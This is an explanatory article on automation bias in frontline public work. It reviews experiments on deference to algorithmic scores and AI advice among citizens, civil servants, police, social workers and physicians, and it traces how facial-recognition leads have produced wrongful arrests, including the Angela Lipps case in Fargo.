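# How police, welfare and border staff rely on AI tools, and how over-reliance and bias can be recognised and countered

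## What is automation bias, and where does it enter frontline work?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists began studying it among pilots in the early 1990s. It now also matters to police forces, welfare agencies and border services, whose staff increasingly make decisions about people with a match, a score or a ready-made draft on screen. The software advises these staff, and governments count on them to catch its mistakes, so much depends on whether they check.

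### Frontline officials and their discretion

Patrol officers, benefits caseworkers and passport officers are frontline officials, public employees who deal with people directly and make decisions about them. Researchers also call them street-level bureaucrats, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, first published in 1980, he argued that these fairly junior employees have huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and too few resources, yet hold a great deal of discretion, meaning the authority to choose among several lawful courses of action. For example, a statute may allow a stop on "reasonable suspicion", or a benefit for someone who "cooperates" with a job search, but an official still has to judge whether a particular person meets the test.

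Frontline conditions make automated advice attractive. Officials must make a judgement with the person standing in front of them, often with a queue behind. A patrol officer knows almost nothing about a stranger, and a caseworker may have only a form, two payslips and a note from a colleague who has since left. An AI tool fills the gap with a specific answer that takes the official no effort to obtain. To check it, the official must phone an employer, open a second database or ask the claimant for papers and wait a week, while other cases wait. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes a recurring worry in public administration research that digital tools may narrow officials' discretion or shape their judgement in unintended ways.

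### Five kinds of output

The tools differ in what they put in front of the official. The examples below are invented, but ordinary.

| Output | Everyday example | What the official still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity match | A detective uploads a still from a shop's camera and receives a candidate list, a ranked set of similar-looking faces | Whether any of the faces belongs to the person in the still |
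| Risk score or flag | A caseworker opens a housing claim and sees a red "high risk" label beside it | Whether anything in the claim is wrong |
| Eligibility recommendation | Software compares a claimant's declared income with payroll data and proposes a refusal | Whether the payroll data are current, and whether they concern the right person |
| Live alert | An officer's phone buzzes because a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist | Whether to stop the passer-by, within seconds |
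| Draft text | Software turns body-camera audio into a first version of an incident report | Whether the text fits what the officer saw and heard |

These differences affect how strongly people rely on the output. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard review of the older experiments. According to a philosophical account, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the review showed that bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and when it does not indicate how confident it is in each case. On that reasoning, a screen that proposes "refuse" is riskier than one that lists two conflicting income figures. A face match falls somewhere in between, because it is formally a lead for further inquiry but comes with a name and address, which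 makes it easy to treat as an instruction.

### From the cockpit to a definition

Aircraft makers automated the flight deck largely to reduce human error, but researchers then found that automation also introduced new errors. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots who received this advice followed it, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it, while only 25% of those who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

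Most later work cites the laboratory experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended responses. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives the details. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever something on either called for it. Half of them also had the monitoring aid, which announced these events. The experimenters told them that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

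Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, against 0.18 for students who had only their instruments. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though gauges that they knew to be accurate contradicted them. Only one participant followed none. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more events, about 89% against 84%. A public agency can likewise truthfully report that a tool raises average accuracy while its staff miss problems or make errors that they would have avoided alone.

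Automation bias consists of two kinds of error. An error of commission means acting on a wrong automated output. A detective arrests the man at the top of a candidate list although a hospital record in the file places him elsewhere that night. A caseworker stops a benefit because a flag reports undeclared wages, although a letter in the file shows that the job ended in March. An error of omission means missing something because the tool did not flag it. A caseworker closes a child welfare referral because it has a low score, without reading the school's letter about bruises. A patrol officer waves on a car because the plate reader gave no alert, although the driver fits a description from the morning briefing. Errors of commission tend to come to light because the person affected can complain, but an error of omission may go unnoticed by anyone who could complain.

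Unlike the students in the simulator, who had infallible gauges a few centimetres from the aid, frontline officials have only documents, statements and impressions of uneven quality to check it against. They may therefore be slower to recognise a wrong output even when they do look.

Automation bias also presupposes contrary evidence that the person could have used, a limit that practical discussions often ignore. Jovchevski and colleagues define this as information that someone trained for the role could reasonably access and recognise as contradictory, and they conclude that errors forced by an unreasonable workload fall outside the concept. If an agency gives its caseworkers ninety seconds per claim and they approve whatever the software proposes, the main problem is the workload rather than their psychology, and a course on cognitive bias will not fix it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*,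 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, likewise examines causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with the help of more than 100 experts, defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools in tasks including medical diagnosis and everyday writing. The strength and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report also stresses that researchers have little access to data on real use. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) names public administration among the fields where the problem is critical, but its systematic search found only 35 studies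 across all fields.

### Why people follow the machine

The oldest explanation for automation bias is that people avoid mental effort where they can, and an automated cue lets them skip the work of checking. Mosier and colleagues described such cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Bengio and colleagues report a recent randomised experiment that fits this explanation. Its 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

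Skitka tested whether people still favour the machine when checking other evidence takes no effort. In one of three scenario studies, 61 students imagined that they supervised a nuclear reactor. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating, and the experimenters told the students what each source showed and gave its reliability in figures. Scores could run from −1, for always following the gauges, to +1, for always following the computer. The average was 0.04, so on average the students had no preference for the machine. Skitka concluded that people who make these errors mostly fail to look for other evidence, rather than looking at it and dismissing it.

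In the same study, students tended to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially when inaction might release radioactivity. This matters to police and child protection because flags, alerts and matches are nearly always prompts to act. An official who follows one may be doing so out of fear of the consequences of doing nothing, and might have followed a colleague's tip just as readily.

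Other researchers put more weight on trust, particularly the belief that the machine is better at the job. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants played a game and had to judge whether a partner would cooperate. Among those who had already judged this very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert.

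The effort and trust explanations have different implications for remedies. Putting contrary evidence in plain view should help officials who fail to look for it, but it will not help much if they look and defer anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence, and the second strong automation bias, in which the person has taken it in and still follows the tool. The strong form is contested, since someone unsure of their own judgement may have good reason to defer. Their best evidence for it is a study by Rosbach and colleagues of 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's; 29 of these changes improved the estimate and 38 replaced a correct one with an error.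 Those 38 errors are about 7% of all estimates, well below the rate Skitka found among students who had to look for the evidence themselves. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the resulting errors larger. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that failure to look causes more of the harm.

A third explanation is that people feel less responsible for what happens when they feel that the automation is in charge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc adopt the term "moral buffer" for this. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those figures come from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the task, so some may have been trying to explain their own performance to themselves.

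Self-protection can produce the same behaviour without misplaced trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. In such cases, the institution has to change the consequences officials face for an override, which is a decision that departs from the tool's output.

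### Errors that resemble it

People can also rely on automation too little. Much of the vocabulary still comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Here, over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. When rejection becomes general distrust, researchers call it algorithm aversion, which often begins after people have seen a system fail. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that operators often both over-rely and under-rely on automation.

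Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mainly to false alarms, which are common when a system searches for something rare. Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a camera and two of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects nine in ten listed people and wrongly flags one in a thousand unlisted people, it will produce about two correct alerts and ten false ones. Officers who learn that most alerts are wrong will start to ignore them, including the correct ones. Designers will miss this problem if they look only at the error rate and forget how rare listed people are.

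Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief about the person. It is harder to spot because it looks like independent judgement. A caseworker might act on a fraud flag against an immigrant family but set aside the same flag on a local shopkeeper. A conscientious reviewer would also override the tool some of the time, so the pattern shows only across many cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that a computer's apparent neutrality could license an official to act on a prejudice when they would otherwise have hesitated, though their own Dutch experiments found no automation bias and mixed evidence of selective adherence.

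Selective adherence is a special case of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring information that supports what one already thinks. A detective who has settled on a suspect, for example, will read an ambiguous alibi against him even if no one has run a face search. In automation bias, the belief comes from the tool, and the official may have had no view beforehand. Automation bias can lead to confirmation bias, as when a detective accepts a face-search match as the suspect and then looks for evidence that fits.

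All of these are faults in how people use a tool, separate from bias in the tool itself. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used an algorithm that took nationality as a predictive feature, so the output was skewed before any official saw it. Officials who defer to such output pass the skew on to the people concerned. But a tool with no skew can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose that software flags 100 claims in each of two groups and is wrong about half of them in both. If caseworkers cannot tell correct flags from wrong ones, and act on 90 in the first group and 60 in the second, about 45 innocent claimants lose money in the first and about 30 in the second. The software would still pass an audit that looked only at the software, because its error rates are equal for both groups.

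## Do officials defer to AI advice, or only when it agrees with them?

Much of the classic evidence on automation bias comes from students in simulators and from aviation and medicine. Experiments with public employees are newer, and their results look more reassuring. When Dutch civil servants saw a low algorithmic score that clashed with other evidence, most of them went with the other evidence. Dutch police officers trusted a tool's advice more when it matched their experience. But the experiments removed most of the conditions under which people stop checking, so they don't show that frontline officials rarely defer to machines. Preferring advice that fits one's experience is also often sensible, so the police result doesn't establish that this preference is officials' main weakness.

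### Three Dutch experiments with a doubtful score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a record of teaching well. Each participant played a member of a Dutch school board, which in reality can include parents and other volunteers. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, the participant saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others that consultants had. All of them read that the scores were 95% accurate.

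The three scores were always 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, and one of the other two had the negative one. Anyone who dropped the teacher with the 4 had therefore followed the score against the written evidence. If people over-trust machines in particular, more of them should do this when the score comes from an algorithm. Earlier studies of risk scores in American courts compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so they could not show whether people were responding to the algorithm or to any number that looked expert.

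In study 1, conducted with 605 Dutch citizens in February 2020, 11.5% of those shown an algorithm's score followed it, compared with 11.9% of those shown the consultants' score. About eight in ten dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whoever had produced the score. In study 2, a month later with 904 other citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Across both studies, the odds of following the score were 1.07 times as high for the algorithm as for the consultants, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.48, so a modest effect is still possible. At the upper end of that interval, about 15% of people would follow the algorithm if 10.5% followed the consultants.

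Study 2 also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the 4 had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. For the others, she had a typical Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher was called El Amrani, against 8.6% when she had the Dutch surname (an odds ratio of 1.50). The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the surname made no difference, was 0.04 on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and 0.08 on the usual two-sided test. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, so the one-sided test is defensible, but the result is fragile. Only about 47 people in one group and 35 in the other followed the score. When the researchers left out participants who had not read the task properly,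 the gap shrank to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample.

The gap also came almost entirely from the people who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% followed the score against El Amrani and 6.2% followed it against the teacher with the Dutch surname. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p=0.15), and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. But there was hardly any in the algorithm group alone, so these results don't support the worry that an algorithm's apparent neutrality gives people licence to act on a prejudice.

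In Study 3, 1,345 Dutch civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies did the same task. They followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (p=0.006), and the surname effect reversed, with the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less likely to lose her job (p=0.02). The table shows the share of participants in each group who followed the low score despite the written evidence. The rows on surnames cover only participants of Dutch descent.

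| | Study 1: citizens | Study 2: citizens | Study 3: civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch surname | n/a | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan surname | n/a | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The results of study 3 are harder to interpret because it took place in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. A third of the participants named that scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in public use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider whether professional training had taught civil servants to set prejudice aside, but they doubt it, since other research has found discrimination among experienced officials. They accept that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as the invitation came from a panel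 with links to the government. They think it more likely that the scandal had made civil servants more wary.

The paper reports that among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a gap that could easily be chance. This is only suggestive, because people who had missed the winter's biggest political story probably differed from their colleagues in other ways too. Participants who were really wary of algorithms would also have given the same answers as those who wanted to look good. Either way, the experiment suggests that officials' readiness to follow a tool can change with the news, but it cannot show how long such a change lasts.

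Records of real decisions also provide evidence for selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study by Stevenson (2018) of criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made risk assessment mandatory before trial. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Judges are more independent than most caseworkers, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the courts. Still, the study covers several years of decisions about real people, made outside an experiment.

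### Police officers and the escape route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch police officers scenarios in which offenders had just fled a crime and the officer had to choose one of two locations to help fence off the area. A mock AI tool, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had already learned from interviews with officers which location experience would favour. After the robbery of a cash machine, for example, officers expect the offenders to head for the motorway in a fast car. In that scenario, the tool recommended the location by the motorway to some participants and the other location to others, with or without a short reason. Each officer could complete three scenarios, and together they completed 294.

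The officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.25 for advice that matched police experience, whether or not it came with a reason. For advice that contradicted police experience, it averaged 4.73 without a reason and 4.98 with one. The effect of matching was statistically significant (p=0.003), but the effect of giving a reason was not (p=0.33). Selten and colleagues concluded that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

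Even advice that contradicted officers' experience scored above 4, the midpoint of the trust scale. The groups also differed in their general trust in technology, which averaged 5.60 among officers who received matching advice without a reason and 5.03 among those who received contradictory advice without one. That gap is about as large as the gap between the same two groups in trust in the advice. The researchers think that the advice itself may have affected how officers answered the general question, and that the difference mattered little. Among officers who received a reason, general trust was nearly equal between the groups, and matching advice scored only about a quarter of a point higher than contradictory advice.

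Trust is also only an indirect measure of behaviour. The article does not report how often officers followed each kind of advice, but it does report that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (p=0.045). The link is weak. In the appendix's regression, a rise in trust from 4.73 to 5.26 goes with a rise in the chance of following the advice from roughly 56% to 59%. Another group of officers chose a location without any recommendation, but the researchers excluded it because it did not bear on their hypotheses. A comparison with that group could have shown whether the advice changed officers' choices.

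Trusting advice more when it fits one's experience is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer picks the right one of two locations 70% of the time, and the tool is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the officer's. When the two agree, they are right about 84% of the time, but when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The officer should therefore trust a matching recommendation more. Preferring matching advice becomes a bias if the officer discounts contradictory advice more than the tool's past performance justifies. The experiment could not test this, because the mock tool had no past performance and the scenarios had no true escape route.

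Even a modest preference for advice that agrees with their own views limits how well officers can review a tool's recommendations. Selten and colleagues point out that officers will not correct a tool's errors when those errors fit their own prejudices. If a tool keeps sending patrols to a neighbourhood that officers already regard as trouble, they will raise few objections. If someone then corrects the tool's bias, its new recommendations will seem wrong to the same officers, and a good explanation may not persuade them.

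### Social workers who combine tool and judgement

Interviews show more of how officials combine a tool's output with their own view. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) asked 13 practitioners in children's services to talk through three realistic cases. They worked at four sites in the United States and the United Kingdom that used or planned to use one of three decision tools. Her term "artificing" means weighing a tool's output together with professional judgement and being willing to change a decision because of that output. It adapts "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on a decision that is good enough given limited time and information.

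Nine of the 13 artificed, five ignored the tool and one deferred to it (two people fell into two groups). One artificer said that a high risk score on a case that needed no response "makes me think again a little bit about it". Those who ignored the tool often misunderstood it. Some believed it could not take account of written case notes, although both AI tools did. Others had been let down by the tool. One practitioner visited a school to discuss a child it had flagged as high risk, and learned there that the child had died.

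Seven of the nine artificers also let their own biases affect the decision. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance. A week earlier, the team had taken no action on an almost identical case, and that child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said this would make them more cautious about the boy's case. Snow calls this recall bias, which means giving too much weight to an example that comes easily to mind, although she admits that some of them may have been learning sensibly from experience. Others set the low rating aside because they already believed that poor attendance signals trouble at home.

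The one practitioner who deferred was considering a child with five risk flags, though her own dealings with the family had given her no cause for concern. She said she would investigate immediately. Earlier in the interview she had said that even five flags would not guide her decision, which is a reason to be careful with what officials say about their own reliance. Snow suspects that she answered more from fear of missing a child in danger than from faith in the tool. No one closed a case because of a low score when their own judgement was against closing it. That fits Skitka's finding that people tend to follow whichever source favours action.

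Snow's evidence is weakest on how common deference is. Two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in everyday work, so staff there were guessing how they would behave. One practitioner said staff had instructions not to base a decision solely on the tool, and few people will tell an interviewer that they ignore such an instruction. Some participants expected deference to become a problem once the tools became routine.

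More recent interviews in the British public sector suggest that they had reason to worry. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026) described public servants who trust AI output without much reflection. One recalled a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If she had not read it, the participant said, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. This account is second-hand and describes an error that was caught, and nobody knows how many summaries go unread.

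### What a vignette leaves out

The Dutch experiments are vignette studies, in which participants read a short invented case and say what they would do. Researchers can change a single detail, such as a surname, and keep everything else the same. This makes vignettes good for isolating causes, but much less useful for estimating how often officials make mistakes at work.

The school board experiments measured whether people follow a machine more than they follow a human adviser. But an agency about to buy a tool needs to know how often its staff will follow the tool when it is wrong. If caseworkers accept 40% of wrong recommendations whether they come from software or a consultant, the comparison shows no automation bias, even though claimants still lose their money.

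The school board task had no right answer either. Participants read that the scores were 95% accurate but had no such figure for the written evaluations. Anyone who believed the 95% figure could reasonably drop the teacher who scored 4, and by that reasoning the large majority who overrode the score relied on it too little. Some of those who seemed to follow the score may also have answered carelessly. In the algorithm group of study 1, 11.5% followed the score, but almost as many (11.2%) dropped the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation.

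The layout of the task probably matters most. Participants saw the score and the written evaluation side by side in one small table, so finding the contrary evidence took no effort. The low rates of deference fit Skitka's conclusion that people mostly fail to look for other evidence. At work, a caseworker sees a red flag at once, but the letter that refutes it may be many pages into a scanned file.

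The participants also had no history with the tool. A caseworker who has checked 200 flags and found 190 of them correct will find it harder to check the next one carefully. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the participants' inexperience may be why their results differ from those in aviation and health care, where people have routinely used reliable automation for years. They expect deference could grow as officials gain experience with tools that perform well. Selten and colleagues add that officers in the field work in small teams, under pressure to decide quickly. Neither study tested these conditions.

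The Dutch experiments also could not detect errors of omission. Every scenario gave participants a case and asked for a decision, so no one could overlook it.

Officials may resist bad advice simply because they know their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where participants earn more by hurrying. These participants had no stake in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias, and the four that found none also used experts on familiar tasks. The survey suggests that a large part of the cause was that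 participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. But the studies are few and differ in many other ways, and a caseworker with a backlog has both an expert's knowledge and a strong reason to hurry.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) points the same way. Cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point were less susceptible to automation bias than a similar sample of the general public, and their views of AI were closer to what the technology can do. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI. Selection is another possible reason, because the academy chooses its cadets and they choose to attend. The results also indicate that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need different remedies, since reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

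### Scoring reliance against the right answer

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know the correct answers and what each participant would have decided alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment that met both conditions, though with doctors rather than officials. The 46 physicians answered clinical questions both unaided and with advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and drafting tools. Across 736 pairs of answers, their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the advice.

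Despite that improvement, physicians made errors in both directions. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer in 64.3% of cases and under-relied on the model in the rest. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 64.6% of cases and gave it up in the rest. The confidence interval for that last figure is wide, from 51% to 78%, but even at the favourable end, physicians gave up about one in five correct answers after bad advice. Comparing a machine with a human adviser would not have revealed either kind of error.

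The results also depended heavily on citations. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted 77% of the correct recommendations, against 34% without one. They resisted only 35% of the wrong recommendations with a citation, against 92% without. The researchers sorted the answers by whether a citation supported them, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Even so, the physicians' response contrasts sharply with that of the Dutch police officers, whose trust hardly changed when the tool gave a one-sentence reason. A citation may persuade people because it suggests that someone has already checked the advice. Draft decisions in a benefits office could have the same effect if they quote a regulation and paragraph number, since a tired caseworker may take the reference as proof without opening it.

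## How does a face match turn into a wrongful arrest?

In the Dutch school board experiments, the evidence against a doubtful score was shown right beside it. A detective with a face match has to look for that evidence, and in the known wrongful arrests police mostly did not look until the person was in custody. Instead, they often asked someone else to compare the same two faces. When a detective, a witness, a prosecutor and a judge then all accepted the match, most of their agreement came from that one resemblance, even though it looked like several pieces of evidence.

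### From a camera still to a name

Live facial recognition checks people walking past a camera against a watchlist. The best-known wrongful arrests followed retrospective searches, which are run after a crime. A retrospective search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the faces with the highest scores make up the candidate list.

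A face match score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person, and it depends heavily on the image police search with. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) explains in a letter to a Maryland police chief that blur, shadow, angle and expression all affect accuracy, and that a list of possible matches can include hundreds of people. At most one of them is the person police want, and that person may not be in the database.

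Searching a bigger database can turn up more innocent people who resemble the suspect. According to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, 221 agencies can search FACESNXT, a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos. If only one innocent face in a million looked enough like the probe image to reach the list of candidates, a search of all 40 million photos would still return about 40 wrong ones. A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains closer look-alikes, and more of them live far from the crime scene.

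An analyst or detective then picks a candidate, whose name goes into the case file. Later readers won't know how many other faces were on the list, how high the score was or which image the search used unless someone records these details.

A search can help to show whose face is in the probe image, but police still have to establish that the person in the image committed the crime. If the culprit used someone else's photo, even a correct match will identify someone other than the culprit.

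### Why a second look adds so little

The detective's natural next step is to compare the candidate's photo with the still by eye. The software chose the candidate out of millions because the two images look alike, so the detective will probably see a likeness whether or not the candidate is guilty. The comparison is therefore not an independent check, though it feels like one.

Knowing about the match also changes how people judge the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw each pair with a label saying a computer had already judged the faces to be the same person or different people. Others saw the same labels attributed to a human, and a third group saw no labels. The labels moved the ratings by about a full step on the scale. Volunteers could tell matching pairs from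 non-matching ones equally well with or without labels, but a "same person" label made them accept a weaker likeness as a match.

The labels influenced volunteers equally whether they were thought to come from a computer or a human, although volunteers trusted human identification less. Similarly, citizens in the school board experiments followed an algorithm about as often as they followed consultants. The result for face labels also suggests that telling officers to look more carefully won't solve the problem, because the volunteers were already paying attention. However, the volunteers were not police officers and nothing depended on their answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different in police work.

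### Why a line-up misleads the witness

Police often show the candidate's photo to a witness in a photo array, which usually has one picture of the suspect and five of "fillers", people whom police know to be innocent. The fillers help test the witness, because if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who is guessing will pick the suspect about one time in six.

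A face search spoils this test. The software selected the suspect because they closely resemble the culprit, while the fillers usually need only fit a general description. An innocent look-alike therefore stands out, and an honest witness may pick that person because their face is the closest to the one the witness remembers. In August 2025, a federal court in Michigan wrote in *Woodruff v. Oliver* that putting a false match in an array is "likely to cause the false match to be selected". The case concerned Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested when she was eight months pregnant.

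Picking a suspect from a photo array is weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would be a look-alike, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half of all face-search leads are right and that witnesses pick the true culprit 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance that the suspect is guilty from 50% to about 86%. If they would pick an innocent look-alike 50% of the time, it raises the chance to only about 55%. A prosecutor would see the same signed statement in both cases.

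Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups that a face search had tainted. Asking someone who knows the suspect to confirm the match isn't necessarily safer. Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to do this. The officer confirmed the match, then withdrew the identification too late to prevent Sawyer's arrest.

The last people to review the case before an arrest are usually a prosecutor and a judge, who work from the detective's summary. If the summary says that a witness picked out the suspect but omits the face search that came before, they can't know that the witness's choice depended on the search. Detroit police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face-search lead and a line-up.

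### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. West Fargo police ran the photo from one of the cards through software from Clearview AI, a company with a database of billions of photos from the internet. The police said the software identified "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps", a grandmother from Tennessee (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*).

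West Fargo police gave this result to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it, but did not seek charges against Lipps themselves. They said in a statement in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the West Fargo incident.

According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), a Fargo detective acted on the lead by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo, and she became a suspect. According to the police department's timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026), police sent the file to the county prosecutor on June 2. On July 1, the prosecutor issued charges, and a judge signed a warrant and authorised extradition.

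US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to Fargo. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* cites court records about unrelated probation violations, which may explain part of that time. In Fargo, her lawyer obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges and she left jail on December 24, 163 days after her arrest.

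No Fargo detective interviewed her until December 19. The department says it learned only on December 5 that she was in custody, but Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, reports that six of its detectives received an email about the arrest in July.

Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, first defended the case in March 2026 by saying that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had found probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. About a week later, he admitted errors. His detectives had assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photos, which showed the woman in the bank. West Fargo had searched only with the picture on the fake card, which could have shown anyone. When Fargo finally sent the surveillance photos to the state's intelligence centre, it returned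 other potential suspects.

Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The table compares her main allegations with the city's position, taken from the chief's press conference in March and the city's formal answer to the suit. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* describes that answer.

| Issue | What Lipps alleges | What the city admits or denies |
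|---|---|---|
| The image | Police searched with a photo from a fake card and not with the footage | The chief admitted this and called the detectives' assumption wrong |
| Other evidence | The detective checked no travel or bank records and ignored differences in appearance, including her neck tattoo | The chief admitted that police overlooked steps, but the city denies that the detective did no further investigation |
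| The warrant | The detective presented a lead as a positive identification | Denied |
| Policy and training | The city's policies and training were inadequate | The city admits that it had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, but denies inadequate supervision |

According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, she also alleges that West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The police haven't confirmed all of this. Their statement mentions a lack of evidence but doesn't describe how investigators judged the match.

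No court has ruled on Lipps's claims. *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (Electric 94.9, 2026) reported in December that the city wanted the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would stop her from bringing it again. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her in a way that lets them refile. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), her lawyer said the authorities had never formally cleared her.

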